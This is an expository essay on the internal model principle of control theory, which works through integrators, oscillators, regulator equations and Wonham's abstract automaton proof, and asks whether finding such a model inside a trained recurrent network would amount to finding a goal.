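# The Internal Model Principle as a Test for Goal-Directed Networks

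## What would count as finding a goal inside a trained network?

The internal model principle is a family of results in control theory, the mathematics of keeping a quantity such as temperature or speed on target despite outside disturbances. According to the principle, a system that keeps a quantity on target against a whole class of disturbances, even after small changes in the thing it controls, must contain a part that can generate those disturbances itself. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* credits the best-known version to Francis and Wonham, who proved it for linear systems in the mid-1970s.

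Engineers who design a controller on paper know what each part is for, but nobody writes down what the parameters of a trained neural network do. A training procedure adjusts these parameters, often millions of them, until the network's outputs score well. If a trained network keeps something on target, investigators can use the internal model principle to look for something specific inside it, namely an internal model. The hope is that finding one would amount to finding a goal.

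### A thermostat and a steering network

A thermostat holds a house at a chosen temperature while people open doors and the weather changes. *ECE 486 Control Systems*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Illinois, uses this example to introduce the standard vocabulary. The house is the *plant*, the thing under control. The thermostat is the *controller*, which takes in measurements and acts on the plant, in this case through a furnace. The *error signal* is the difference between the chosen temperature and the measured one. *Feedback* means that the controller's action depends on what it measures.

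Boyd, in *Feedback control systems*, calculates how much feedback reduces error. An electric heater has to bring a plate to 150°F in a room at 70°F, and each watt raises the plate by one degree, so the job takes 80 watts. If 5 watts of stray heat leak into the plate, a controller that supplies a constant 80 watts without measuring anything leaves the plate 5 degrees too hot. A feedback controller that starts from 80 watts and cuts the power by 10 watts for every degree of excess leaves it less than half a degree too hot. In general, feedback of this kind divides the error by 1 + αk (11 in this example), where α is the number of degrees per watt and k is the number of watts removed per degree of excess.

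No finite k entirely removes the half-degree error, because this controller departs from 80 watts only when there is an error. The usual fix is to add an *integrator*, a running total of past error that also adjusts the heater's power. While the plate is too hot, the total keeps changing and the power keeps falling. Both stop changing only when the error is zero, and by then the integrator contributes exactly minus 5 watts, which cancels the stray heat. It holds that value as long as the error stays at zero. An integrator can do this for any constant disturbance, and in that sense Sontag counts it as an internal model of such disturbances.

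The stray heat comes from a source that the heater cannot affect. Control theorists call this source the *exosystem* and give it its own state and law of motion. For constant disturbances, the law is that the state never changes. An outdoor temperature that swings up and down once a day needs two variables, whose rates of change are ẇ₁ = w₂ and ẇ₂ = −ω²w₁, where ω sets the length of the cycle. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) treats a class of disturbances as everything that one exosystem can produce as its starting state varies, such as every constant, or every daily swing whatever its size and timing. Wonham called the exosystem a "convenient fiction", as Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) recall in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, because it is a placeholder for whatever the controller has to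 withstand. An engineer can choose an exosystem that suits the job, but someone investigating a network that nobody designed has to choose one and justify the choice.

A trained network can replace the thermostat as the controller. *RNN Controller for Lane-Keeping Systems with Robustness and Safety Verification* (Quan, Kim and Chung, 2023) uses one to keep a simulated car in its lane. The network is recurrent, which means it carries a set of numbers, its *state*, from each time step to the next, so its output depends on the past as well as the latest measurement. At each step it receives the car's distance from the lane centre, measured at a point some way ahead, and the car's angle to the road, and it outputs a steering angle. The car's sideways motion is the plant, the distance from the lane centre is the error signal, and the bends in the road are the disturbance. A change of speed alters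 the plant itself, because the same steering angle moves a fast car sideways sooner than a slow one.

Quan and colleagues trained the network on data from a conventional controller that plans ahead using equations for the car. They then proved that the car and network together stay stable over a range of speeds, put a bound on the lane offset, and ran the network on simulated highways with bends it had not been trained on. This behaviour is robust, but it is weaker than the *robust regulation* assumed in the principle, because a bounded offset need not shrink to zero. Robust regulation means driving the error to zero for every signal in the class, and still doing so after small changes in the plant.

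In the earlier paper *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) also trained a recurrent network of the same general design, with a state of sixteen numbers, to steer a vehicle. They named road curvature as a disturbance but held it at zero, so their network never encountered a bend and did not need to model one. They call such a network a *policy*, the usual word in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The word is useful because it can describe anything that takes in observations, updates an internal state and puts out actions, whether or not it has goals.

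### Behaviour and structure

Anyone watching the car would say that it is trying to stay in its lane. This describes the car's behaviour, since it ends up near the middle of the lane from many starting points and on many roads, but not how the network produces that behaviour. The note *Behavior versus structure* compares this difference to the one between a function and an algorithm. Quicksort and bubble sort return the same sorted list for any given input but use quite different steps.

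With sorting algorithms the difference hardly matters to the user, because the outputs agree on every input, but nobody can observe a trained network on every input. In a 70°F room with no stray heat, Boyd's two heater controllers, one that measures nothing and one with feedback, both supply exactly 80 watts and bring the plate to 150°F. Nobody could tell them apart from a record of power and temperature taken under those conditions. But if each watt later heats the plate by only 0.9 of a degree, the plate ends up 8 degrees too cold without feedback and 0.8 degrees too cold with it. Two steering networks trained on a circular track at a single speed could differ in the same way. One might learn to hold the wheel at a fixed angle and the other to correct its offset. Their training scores could match perfectly, and the difference might not show until someone tried them on a tighter bend.

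Good results across many environments do not prove that a network contains a goal either. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* gives the example of mazes without loops, where a policy could always reach the exit by following the rule "stay against the left wall", without a plan or a map. It also describes a giant look-up table that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. Such a table can copy any well-performing policy for a limited time, but its length grows exponentially with that time, so a cap on the length of the policy's description would exclude it.

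These examples bear on a question that Scott Garrabrant raised in a 2019 post, whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth took it up in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), and it is now called the *agent-structure problem*. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* adopts the working hypothesis that agent structure has three components: a model of the world, a module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of values that selects among the outcomes. The hoped-for theorem would guarantee a minimum amount of agent structure, given the length of a policy's description, how long the policy ran and how far it fell short of ideal performance. The post doesn't define the amount of agent structure, so this is still the outline of a conjecture.

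Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* argues that it would be useful to know whether behaviour implies agent structure, whatever the answer. If it does, measuring a system's performance from outside gives a lower bound on how agent-like the system is. If it doesn't, there can be systems that perform reliably across many environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects these to be less dangerous. That expectation seems hasty, because a system that reliably brings about a harmful result does the harm whatever its internal structure, though lacking an agent's structure might narrow the range of situations in which it does so.

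The kind of result wanted here is what johnswentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, calls a *selection theorem*, a result about what sort of agent natural selection, training or a market will favour in some broad class of environments. The internal model principle looks like a candidate because it implies that a system that succeeds at a task must have a particular part. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, lists it among the forerunners of newer selection theorems, and distinguishes showing that a good controller *can* work by means of a model, as much of classical control theory does, from showing that it *must*. Only a result of the second kind lets us draw conclusions about a network whose workings are unknown. Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that a system must draw distinctions its tasks never test. This limit applies to a steering network that has only ever seen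 straight roads.

The principle would solve only a small part of the agent-structure problem. The note *World model* describes a world model as something that lets an agent predict the outcomes of the actions it might take. An integrator only continues one kind of signal. It doesn't predict the outcomes of actions, and it has no planning module or ranking of outcomes. It could reveal a goal only in the sense that a thermostat has one, which is a quantity that the system's own workings hold on target. Finding even that would be new for most trained networks.

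Structure of this kind lets us predict behaviour under some untested conditions. With an integrator, the heater brings the plate to its target under any constant leak of heat, including sizes that nobody has tried. Under a leak that grows steadily, the plate stays off target by a fixed amount. *Behavior versus structure* asserts that agent-like structure implies agent-like behaviour in general. The heater suggests a narrower claim, that the good behaviour extends to the class of disturbances that a part such as the integrator can generate and is not guaranteed outside it.

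### Which way the inference runs

The principle has the form "if $R$ and $A$, then $M$", where $R$ is robust regulation against some class of disturbances, $A$ is the technical assumptions, and $M$ is the presence of a part that can generate that class. Sontag calls it a "mold" for many theorems rather than a theorem, since each version has its own $A$ and its own exact meaning for $R$ and $M$. Some assumption is always necessary. Sontag gives the example of a system whose output is zero whatever the input, which regulates perfectly but contains no model of anything.

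A system without the model therefore either fails to regulate robustly or breaks one of the assumptions. If investigators could show that no part of a steering network can generate the curvature of a certain family of bends, that would be evidence against its holding the lane robustly on those bends. In practice, this inference is limited in two ways. First, the theorem concerns errors that go to zero, and the heater with plain feedback came within half a degree without an integrator. As Bin and colleagues explain, error feedback alone can make the remaining error small if it reacts very strongly to each deviation, while an internal model brings the error to zero with a moderate reaction. A trained network's error is hardly ever exactly zero, so a missing model is weak evidence against regulation that is good but not perfect. Second, a failed search proves little. Investigators often look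 for a variable in a network with a *probe*, a small model trained to read the variable off the network's internal activity, and a probe can miss a variable that is there.

The inference that a test for goals would most like to make goes from $M$ to $R$, and this reverses the theorem. A weather-forecasting program contains a far better model of the outdoor temperature than any thermostat, and it heats no houses. Finding a model may still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

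$$\frac{P(R \mid M)}{P(\text{not } R \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid R)}{P(M \mid \text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)}$$

When the theorem's assumptions hold, every network that regulates the quantity contains the model, so $P(M \mid R) = 1$. The strength of the evidence from finding the model then depends on how often networks that do *not* regulate the quantity also contain it. If one in five did, finding the model would multiply the odds of regulation by five, but if nearly all did, the odds would barely change. The theorem does not give this frequency, which could well be high for networks whose training rewards prediction.

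Engineers infer regulation from an internal model, but they also know how the model is connected to the rest of the system. Bin and colleagues recount that research in the 1970s showed error feedback and an internal model to be both necessary and sufficient for robust regulation in linear systems. The model has to take its input from the error and act on the plant, within a stable loop. Biologists and neuroscientists, who did not build the systems they study, use the necessity result to decide where to look. An investigator with a trained network starts in the same position, and has to establish separately what the model takes as input, what it acts on, and whether the loop is stable.

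Finding a goal in the steering network means answering three questions. The first is which quantity the network holds steady. Quan and colleagues trained it to copy another controller's steering, so the lane offset is only the obvious candidate, and there is more than one offset. The offset at the car and the offset at the point ahead can both be zero on a straight road. On a steady bend, if the car holds one at zero, the other will generally not be zero, so an investigator can use bends to separate them. The second question is what the network models. The principle requires a model of whatever generates the bends, whereas a part that predicts how the car responds to steering is a model of the plant. The third is whether the network uses its model to hold the quantity steady, because it could contain a clear estimate of curvature that has no effect on the steering. Settling this requires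 changing the estimate inside the network, leaving the road as it is, and seeing whether the car steers for the bend that the altered estimate describes.

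## Why must a robust regulator contain a model of its disturbances?

In 1976 Francis and Wonham proved the principle for linear systems, whose equations only multiply variables by constants and add the results. They concluded that a controller can keep the error at zero when the plant changes only if it uses feedback of the regulated quantity and contains "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals", as Bin and colleagues quote them. Exogenous signals are the signals the exosystem produces. Their "dynamic structure" is the law by which they change, and "reduplicated" means that the controller may need more than one copy of the model. A plant with a single variable shows why most of these conditions are necessary.

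### One room, several controllers

Let $x$ be how far a room is above its target temperature, $u$ the heating power (negative values cool the room) and $d$ a disturbance:

$$\dot{x} = -ax + bu + d$$

Here $a$ sets how fast the room's temperature drifts back towards zero when left alone, and $b$ is the strength of the heater. Suppose $a = b = 1$ and the disturbance is $d = 1$, which could be steady sunshine. Without control, $x$ rises to 1.

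Proportional control, $u = -9x$, turns the equation into $\dot{x} = -10x + 1$, and the room settles at $x = 0.1$. Raising the gain from 9 to 99 would reduce the error to 0.01, but as with Boyd's heater, no finite gain brings it to zero.

If a sensor measures the sunshine directly, the controller can set $u = -d$ and do without feedback. With $b = 1$, this cancels the disturbance exactly. But if the heater is 10% stronger than its designer believed, so that $b = 1.1$, the same rule gives $\dot{x} = -x - 1.1 + 1$ and the room settles at $-0.1$. Setting $u = -d$ is a simple case of what Isidori and Marconi (2008), in *System Regulation and Design, Geometric and Algebraic Methods*, call dynamic inversion, where the designer calculates the exact input from a perfect description of the plant and the signal.

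An integrator removes the error. Let $z$ accumulate the error, so that $\dot{z} = x$, and let $u = -9x - 25z$. If the system settles, $z$ has stopped changing, so $x$ must be zero whatever the values of $a$, $b$ and $d$. With all three equal to 1, $z$ settles at 0.04, which contributes $-25 \times 0.04 = -1$ to the heating power and cancels the sunshine. If $b$ is 1.1 instead, $z$ settles near 0.036 and the error is still zero. The system settles whenever $b$ and $a + 9b$ are both positive, so the error would still vanish if the heater were ten times stronger or weaker than the designer thought.

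Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, also treats the integrator as an internal model. The integrator shares a law of motion with the exosystem. Once $x = 0$, the integrator obeys $\dot{z} = 0$, just as a constant disturbance obeys $\dot{w} = 0$. Their values still differ, with $z$ at 0.04 and $d$ at 1.

Now let the disturbance be $d = \sin 2t$. Proportional control leaves the room temperature swinging with an amplitude of 0.098, and the integrator brings this down only to 2/29, about 0.069. Cancelling the disturbance requires an input that never stops changing, but the integrator's total changes only while there is an error. An oscillator does not have this limitation:

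$$\dot{z}_1 = z_2, \qquad \dot{z}_2 = -4z_1 + x, \qquad u = -9x - 20z_2$$

When $x = 0$, the equations for $z_1$ and $z_2$ are those of an exosystem that generates sine waves of frequency 2 (in radians per unit of time). The oscillator keeps oscillating without any input, $u$ becomes $-\sin 2t$, and the error falls to zero. The same controller works for a sine wave of any amplitude and phase, as long as the frequency is 2.

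| Controller | Error left by $d = 1$ | Amplitude left by $d = \sin 2t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.1 | 0.098 |
| Proportional and integrator | 0 | 0.069 |
| Proportional and oscillator | 0.1 | 0 |
| Proportional, integrator and oscillator | 0 | 0 |

Against steady sunshine the oscillator is no better than proportional control on its own.

### From zero error to a copy of the exosystem

In the general theorem the exosystem is $\dot{w} = Sw$, where $w$ is a list of numbers and $S$ is a matrix. Isidori and Marconi explain why theorists assume that the designer knows the family of signals but not which member will occur. Measuring the exogenous signal as it happens would make the problem much easier, but this is seldom realistic. A designer who knows nothing about the signal can at best guarantee a bound on the error, whereas knowing the family makes zero error a sensible aim. The theorem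 concerns signals that persist, because a disturbance that fades by itself needs only a stable plant.

*Output regulation and internal model principle*, a chapter of lecture notes from the Swedish university KTH, writes the plant and the error as

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu + Pw, \qquad e = Cx - Qw$$

where $x$ may now be a list of variables, $P$ describes how disturbances enter the plant, and $Qw$ is the target. Let the controller receive only the error:

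$$\dot{z} = G_1 z + G_2 e, \qquad u = Kz + Le$$

The controller with the integrator has this form, with $G_1 = 0$, $G_2 = 1$, $K = -25$ and $L = -9$.

Suppose that the *closed loop*, meaning the plant and the controller together, is stable, so that both return to rest when there is no exogenous signal. Then the effects of their starting states fade, and the exosystem alone determines what they do in the long run: $x = Xw$, $z = Zw$ and $u = Uw$ for some fixed matrices $X$, $Z$ and $U$. Substituting these into the plant's equations and requiring $e = 0$ gives the *regulator equations*:

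$$XS = AX + BU + P, \qquad CX = Q$$

These equations describe the plant, and they have a solution when some input, $Uw$, would hold the error at zero. For the room, $X = 0$ and $Uw = -d/b$. For some plants the equations have no solution. The course notes *Tracking and Regulation* give the example of a pendulum mounted on a cart, which cannot stay at a constant angle away from the vertical unless the cart accelerates forever.

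The model comes from the controller's equations. While the error is zero, the controller receives no input, so $\dot{z} = G_1 z$ and $u = Kz$. Substituting $z = Zw$ and $u = Uw$ gives

$$G_1 Z = ZS, \qquad KZ = U$$

The signals of a linear exosystem are typically sums of simple *modes*, such as a constant or a sine wave. Each mode corresponds to an eigenvalue of $S$, a number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero $v$ satisfies $Sv = \lambda v$. A constant has $\lambda = 0$, and a sine wave of frequency 2 has the pair $\lambda = \pm 2i$. From the equations above,

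$$G_1(Zv) = ZSv = \lambda (Zv)$$

so $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $G_1$, unless $Zv = 0$. But if $Zv = 0$, then $Uv = KZv = 0$, which means that this mode calls for no input. Every mode that the controller has to counteract therefore appears in $G_1$.

This derivation assumes zero error, a stable loop and a controller that receives only the error. It does not assume robustness, and for a plant with one input and one output it does not need to. Laakkonen and Quadrat (2017) prove in *A Fractional Representation Approach to the Robust Regulation Problem for SISO Systems* that every controller that stabilises and regulates such a plant is already robust, by which they mean that it regulates every plant it stabilises.

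Robustness also matters to the assumption that the controller works from the error. The controller that measured the sunshine reached zero error without a model, but it failed when $b$ turned out to be 1.1. Wonham therefore states two results. If a controller uses error feedback and regulates perfectly, it has an internal model. If a controller's perfect regulation is *structurally stable*, meaning that it survives small changes in the system, the controller must have both error feedback and an internal model. Wonham also proves a version of the principle for arbitrary sets and functions.

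Robustness also affects how many copies of the model the regulator needs. Suppose two identical rooms, each with its own heater and proportional control, receive the same steady sunshine. One integrator can serve both. It accumulates $x_1 + x_2$, and each heater subtracts the same multiple of the total. The rooms behave identically, so if the sum is zero, both temperatures are zero. If the second room instead has a larger window that lets in 20% more sun, the integrator still drives $x_1 + x_2$ to zero, but the rooms settle at $-0.01$ and $0.01$. Giving each room its own integrator brings both temperatures to zero, even though the sun is a single disturbance.

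With $p$ regulated outputs, the controller must cancel the effect of each mode on all $p$ of them, and small changes in the plant can alter those $p$ effects independently. The vector $Zv$ must therefore be able to vary in at least $p$ independent directions, all solutions of $G_1 \zeta = \lambda \zeta$. *Robust Controllers for Regular Linear Systems with Infinite-Dimensional Exosystems* (2016) defines a *p-copy internal model* by this condition. According to the theorem in *Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems* (2015), a controller that stabilises the loop regulates a finite number of outputs robustly if and only if it contains such a model. The controllers in *Data-Driven Output Regulation via Internal Model Principle* (2024) still use this construction, with $p$ copies of the exosystem's dynamics driven by the error.

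Francis and Wonham allowed for changes in the plant but not in the controller, as Bin and colleagues stress. If the integrator leaks slightly, so that $\dot{z} = -0.01z + x$, steady sunshine leaves an error of about 0.0004. A leak of 0.1 raises the error to about 0.004. Training is unlikely to bring a leak to exactly zero, so a trained network that regulates well should probably have eigenvalues close to the exosystem's, with an error that shrinks as the match improves.

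### Why the poles must match

Engineers often reach the same result through *transfer functions*. A transfer function is an expression in a variable $s$ that describes how a linear system changes the size and timing of a signal. Setting $s = i\omega$ gives this change for a sine wave of frequency $\omega$, and setting $s = 0$ gives it for a constant signal. The integrator's transfer function is $1/s$, and the oscillator's, from its input $x$ to $z_2$, is $s/(s^2+4)$.

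Write the room's controller as $u = -C(s)x$, where $C = N/D$ is a ratio of two polynomials. The equation for the room becomes $sx = -ax - bC(s)x + d$, and solving for $x$ gives

$$\frac{x}{d} = \frac{1}{s + a + bC(s)} = \frac{D(s)}{(s+a)D(s) + bN(s)}$$

A sine wave of frequency 2 leaves no error only if this fraction is zero at $s = 2i$, which requires $D(2i) = 0$. The controller with the oscillator is $C = 9 + 20s/(s^2+4)$, so $D = s^2 + 4$, which is zero at $\pm 2i$. The controller with the integrator is $C = 9 + 25/s$, so $D = s$. With $a = b = 1$, the fraction is then $s/(s+5)^2$, whose size at $s = 2i$ is the 2/29 found earlier.

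The values of $s$ at which $D$ is zero are the *poles* of the controller. The exosystem's signals also have poles, at 0 for constants and at $\pm 2i$ for sine waves of frequency 2. Because $D$ does not contain $a$ or $b$, no change in the room's parameters can stop the controller's poles from matching those of the signals, provided the loop remains stable. Poles also connect the internal model with the older idea of strong feedback. The controller has unlimited gain at its pole, so the slightest error at that frequency would make its output grow without end. Its gain can be modest at other frequencies.

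Laakkonen and Quadrat prove the general statement for one input and one output in a few lines. Let $p$, $c$ and $\Theta$ be the transfer functions of the plant, the controller and the signal generator, with signs chosen so that the loop multiplies an incoming signal by $1/(1-pc)$. Regulation means that $\Theta/(1-pc)$ and $p\,\Theta/(1-pc)$ are both stable, so neither has a pole that would produce a lasting error. Then

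$$\Theta = \frac{1-pc}{1-pc}\,\Theta = \left[\frac{\Theta}{1-pc}\right] - \left[\frac{p\,\Theta}{1-pc}\right]c$$

The brackets are stable, so any pole in $\Theta$ that stands for a persistent signal has to come from $c$.

*Tracking and Regulation* works through a larger case, in which a cart on a spring has to move to a constant position and stay there despite an oscillating force of frequency 10 whose size and timing are unknown. The notes build the controller around an estimator, which uses the error to estimate the cart's motion, the target and the force. The controller has poles at 0 and $\pm 10i$, "as it must", and two more, at about 6.1 and $-13.1$, that match no signal in the exosystem. The pole at 6.1 would make the controller's output grow exponentially if it ran by itself, and only its connection to the cart prevents this. Someone who examined this controller without knowing its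 purpose would find five modes and would need a hypothesis about the exosystem to pick out the three that model it.

The notes then remove the spring, and the controller no longer has a pole at 0. A cart without a spring stays wherever it comes to rest, so the plant itself supplies the model of a constant position. Anyone who searched only the controller would miss this model. The arrangement isn't robust, because attaching even a weak spring would bring the error back. If a constant force pushed on the same cart, the controller would still need an integrator to supply a constant opposing force.

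*Robust Regulation of MIMO Systems* (Laakkonen, 2017) shows that robust tracking of moving or constant targets requires the controller to contain the model, even without disturbances. When there are disturbances but no targets, the same condition may be too strong. With several inputs and outputs, a controller can regulate one plant perfectly without being robust, as the two rooms illustrate. *A Fractional Representation Approach to the Robust Regulation Problem for MIMO Systems* (Laakkonen, 2020) shows that robustness then requires every transfer function from the exogenous signals to the errors to be zero at every pole of the signal generator, including poles that appear in only one of the target signals.

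### Where the target is

The model in all these controllers represents the disturbance, or how a target moves, not the goal. Two thermostats set to 20°C and 5°C can have identical integrators, with the same $G_1$ and the same poles. They differ only in the setpoint subtracted from the thermometer reading before the result reaches the integrator. If the thermometer reads one degree too high, the thermostat will hold the room exactly one degree too cold, whatever the weather. Its internal model is still intact, so examining the model would not reveal the mistake.

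The quantity a controller holds on target depends on the error signal $e$, which enters through $G_2$. An investigator who has found an internal model can therefore identify this quantity by finding the condition under which the model stops receiving input. For the integrator shared by two rooms, the condition is $x_1 + x_2 = 0$. The designer wanted both rooms on target, but this controller robustly regulates only their average temperature, and it continues to do so after the larger window is installed. By the $p$-copy theorem, a controller with only one copy of a mode can robustly regulate at most one independent quantity against that mode.

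The error signal alone isn't enough either. If the heater's response has the opposite sign, the controller warms a room that is already too warm. The same integrator still receives the error signal, but the loop is no longer stable and the temperature moves further and further from the target.

### Unknown frequencies and nonlinear plants

The oscillator worked because its frequency exactly matched the disturbance's. If the real frequency is 2.1, the same controller leaves an error with an amplitude of about 0.01, a tenth of what proportional control leaves. *Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need for calibration has held regulation theory back more than any shortage of general internal models. It also argues that integral control became the theory's great practical success because the equation $\dot{w} = 0$ contains no parameter to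 calibrate. Most industrial controllers and many living cells use integral control. For disturbances that aren't constant, exact regulation requires an exact model, and in a variable environment there may be no single true parameter value to match.

The usual remedy is an *adaptive* internal model, which adjusts its own parameters during operation. If the frequency is unknown, the designer can treat its square, $\theta$, as one more state of the exosystem:

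$$\dot{w}_1 = w_2, \qquad \dot{w}_2 = -\theta w_1, \qquad \dot{\theta} = 0$$

The controller then contains an oscillator with an adjustable frequency and a stored estimate of $\theta$. Feedback corrects the estimate until the error disappears, and the estimate then stays constant, so it works like an integrator for the parameter. The product $\theta w_1$ makes the enlarged exosystem nonlinear, which puts it outside the 1976 theorem. In a recurrent network of this kind, an investigator would find the frequency in the network's changing state, where it would differ from one disturbance to the next, and not as eigenvalues at $\pm 2i$ of a fixed set of weights.

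Sepulchre and colleagues read the history of the field as evidence that adaptation reduces robustness. *Adaptive and Switching Internal Model Design* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) covers linear plants that are stable, or that feedback has already stabilised, but whose equations the designer doesn't know. Its design puts an adaptive model of the signal outside the feedback loop that stabilises the plant. A network could likewise keep its model of a disturbance separate from the part that makes quick corrections.

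Nonlinear plants change what the controller has to copy. Suppose the plant is $\dot{x} = -x^3 + u$ and the target is $\sin 2t$. Holding $x$ exactly on target requires

$$u = 2\cos 2t + \sin^3 2t = 2\cos 2t + \tfrac{3}{4}\sin 2t - \tfrac{1}{4}\sin 6t$$

The exosystem generates only frequency 2, but the controller must also generate frequency 6. Bin and colleagues credit Huang and Lin with the insight that a good internal model must reproduce the solution of the nonlinear regulator equations, which is the input the plant needs, and not just the exosystem's signal. In a linear plant the distinction hardly matters, because the required input has the same frequencies as the signal. In a nonlinear plant, someone looking only for the disturbance's frequency would find at most part of the model.

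If the plant's equations are polynomials of a known form, the required input usually contains a limited number of frequencies, and a linear model with enough oscillators can cover them. But if a small $x^5$ term is added to the example, the controller also needs frequency 10, and changes of arbitrary form can keep adding frequencies. Bin and colleagues report a proof that under such unstructured changes in a nonlinear plant, no controller with finitely many state variables can keep the error at exactly zero. A recurrent network has finitely many state variables, and most plants it might control are nonlinear. The useful form of the principle for trained networks is therefore approximate. The controller has to generate the larger components of the required input, and the error depends on the components it leaves out.

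The internal model may also be harder to separate from the rest of a nonlinear controller. With a linear plant, an engineer can design the model first, because the exosystem fixes its frequencies, and then design the part that stabilises the loop. Bin and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem in some nonlinear designs. The stabilising part has to suit the internal model, but it also affects what input the plant needs, and so what the model has to generate. Engineers then have to design the two together. Training adjusts a whole network at once, so there is even less reason to expect a block that contains only the model.

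Sepulchre and colleagues propose a weaker aim than zero error, which they call *event regulation*. The controller has to get certain discrete events right, such as when a pendulum passes a given angle, but the motion between events can vary. In one of their simulations, a model neuron receives unwanted current from another neuron, and the controller injects an opposing current based on an internal model of the connection between them. The controller can restore the neuron's original voltage if its model is exact. If the model's parameters are wrong, it can't, but it still suppresses all four unwanted spikes over a range of parameter errors. In another simulation, four model neurons that fire in bursts drive two motors, which keep a pendulum swinging. Feedback advances or delays the bursts when their timing doesn't match the pendulum's. The voltages in the circuit bear no direct relation to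 the pendulum's path, and two adjustable parameters are enough to set the length and frequency of the bursts.

Both controllers still contain something that generates the right pattern of events, so they are evidence that a rough model can be enough, but they don't show that a controller can do without one. Sepulchre and colleagues say that no theory of event regulation exists yet. Until one does, nobody can infer from a network's success at regulating events that it must contain a model. This particularly affects trained networks, because their training often rewards events, such as reaching a destination or avoiding a crash, regardless of the exact path taken.

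## What does the version for arbitrary systems assume and prove?

Francis and Wonham's theorem is about linear systems, and a trained network isn't one, since even a small recurrent network applies nonlinear functions at every step. In the same year, Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, proved a version without linear algebra for abstract automata, which are systems that move from state to state by a fixed rule. Hepburn and Wonham (1984), in *Error feedback and internal models on differentiable manifolds*, extended the idea to smooth nonlinear systems. The version for automata also appears in a textbook by Wonham and Cai, and Wonham's 2018 note states it most simply.

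This version uses only sets and functions, so it can describe anything with states and an update rule, including a recurrent network connected to a simulated road. This generality requires strong assumptions about what the controller does once it is on target.

### A pursuer on a ring

Picture five squares in a circle, numbered 0 to 4. A target moves one square clockwise at every step. A pursuer stays where it is until the target lands on its square, and from then on it moves with the target. If the target is on square $i$ and the pursuer on square $j$, the update rule is

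$$\alpha(i,j) = \begin{cases}(i+1,\; j+1) & \text{if } i=j\\ (i+1,\; j) & \text{if } i\neq j\end{cases}$$

where square 0 follows square 4. The general theorem needs only a few more symbols.

| Symbol | General meaning | On the ring |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ | Joint states of exosystem, plant and controller | 25 pairs $(i,j)$ |
| $\alpha$ | Update rule for joint states | The rule above |
| $\gamma$ | Map from a joint state to the controller's state | $\gamma(i,j)=j$ |
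| $K$ | Target set | The 5 pairs with $i=j$ |
| $E$ | States of the exosystem | The target's square $i$ |
| $X^*$ | Joint states the system settles into | The same 5 pairs |

Wonham makes four assumptions. The first, stability, is that the system reaches $X^*$ from any starting state after finitely many steps and stays there, and that $X^*$ contains exactly one joint state for each state of the exosystem. On the ring, the system reaches $X^*$ in at most four steps. From $(3,2)$, for example, the pursuer stays on square 2 while the target moves through squares 4, 0 and 1 to reach it. The state $(2,2)$ then leads to $(3,3)$, and the two never separate.

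The second assumption, regulation, means that $X^*$ lies inside the target set $K$. On the ring the two sets are equal, but in general $K$ can be larger, and the system may enter $K$ and leave it again before settling.

The third is the autonomy condition. If two joint states in $K$ have the same controller state, their successors must also have the same controller state:

$$\gamma(x)=\gamma(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \gamma(\alpha(x))=\gamma(\alpha(y)) \qquad \text{for all } x,y \text{ in } K$$

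The ring satisfies the condition because a pursuer on square 2 that is on target always goes to square 3. Outside $K$ the condition fails, because a pursuer on square 2 stays there when the target is on square 4. Wonham calls the condition "error feedback" because an error signal drives the controller. On target there is no error, so the controller ignores the outside world, which makes the name confusing at first.

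The last assumption, detectability, requires that any two different states in $X^*$ produce different sequences of controller states. On the ring, the sequences differ from the first step.

A controller can satisfy detectability without having a model of the exosystem. Suppose the exosystem is a string of three binary digits that rotates by one place per step, and the controller displays the first digit. Anyone who watches the display for three steps can work out the whole string, so detectability holds. But the strings 100 and 110 both display 1, and one step later they display 0 and 1. The current digit therefore doesn't determine the next one, so the autonomy condition fails. It should fail here, because the controller only displays part of the string.

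### The proof

The first conclusion is that the controller has its own law of motion on target. Take a controller state $c$ that occurs somewhere in $K$. Choose a joint state $x$ in $K$ with $\gamma(x)=c$, update it, and read off the new controller state:

$$\bar{\alpha}(c) = \gamma(\alpha(x))$$

Several joint states may share the controller state $c$, but by the autonomy condition they all lead to the same next controller state, so $\bar{\alpha}$ is well defined whichever $x$ is chosen. It is also the only rule that gives the controller's next state on target.

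Mathematicians draw this as a square. Both upper corners are the set of settled joint states $X^*$, and both lower corners are the set of controller states. The top edge is the joint update $\alpha$, the bottom edge is the controller's own update $\bar{\alpha}$, and both sides are $\gamma$. The square "commutes", meaning that both routes from the upper left to the lower right end in the same place. From $(2,2)$ on the ring, going across the top gives $(3,3)$, and then going down gives 3. Going down first gives 2, and then going across the bottom gives 3.

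Second, the map from exosystem states to controller states is one-to-one. Suppose two states $x$ and $y$ in $X^*$ had the same controller state. Both are in $K$, so by the autonomy condition their successors also have the same controller state. Those successors are also in $X^*$, so the same argument applies to them and to every later pair. The two sequences of controller states are therefore identical, so by detectability $x$ and $y$ are the same state. Since each exosystem state has its own joint state in $X^*$, no two exosystem states share a controller state.

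Together, the two conclusions mean that while the controller is on target, its states follow a relabelled copy of the exosystem's motion. On the ring, this copy is the rule "add one", and no relabelling is needed.

It follows that the controller needs at least as many states as the exosystem. If the target can start in either direction and then keeps that direction, the exosystem now has ten states, while a pursuer described only by its square has five. To stay with the target, this pursuer must sometimes move from square 2 to square 3 and sometimes from square 2 to square 1, which breaks the autonomy condition. A pursuer that also stores the direction has ten states and can satisfy the condition. The controller must either store the direction or receive it from outside at each step.

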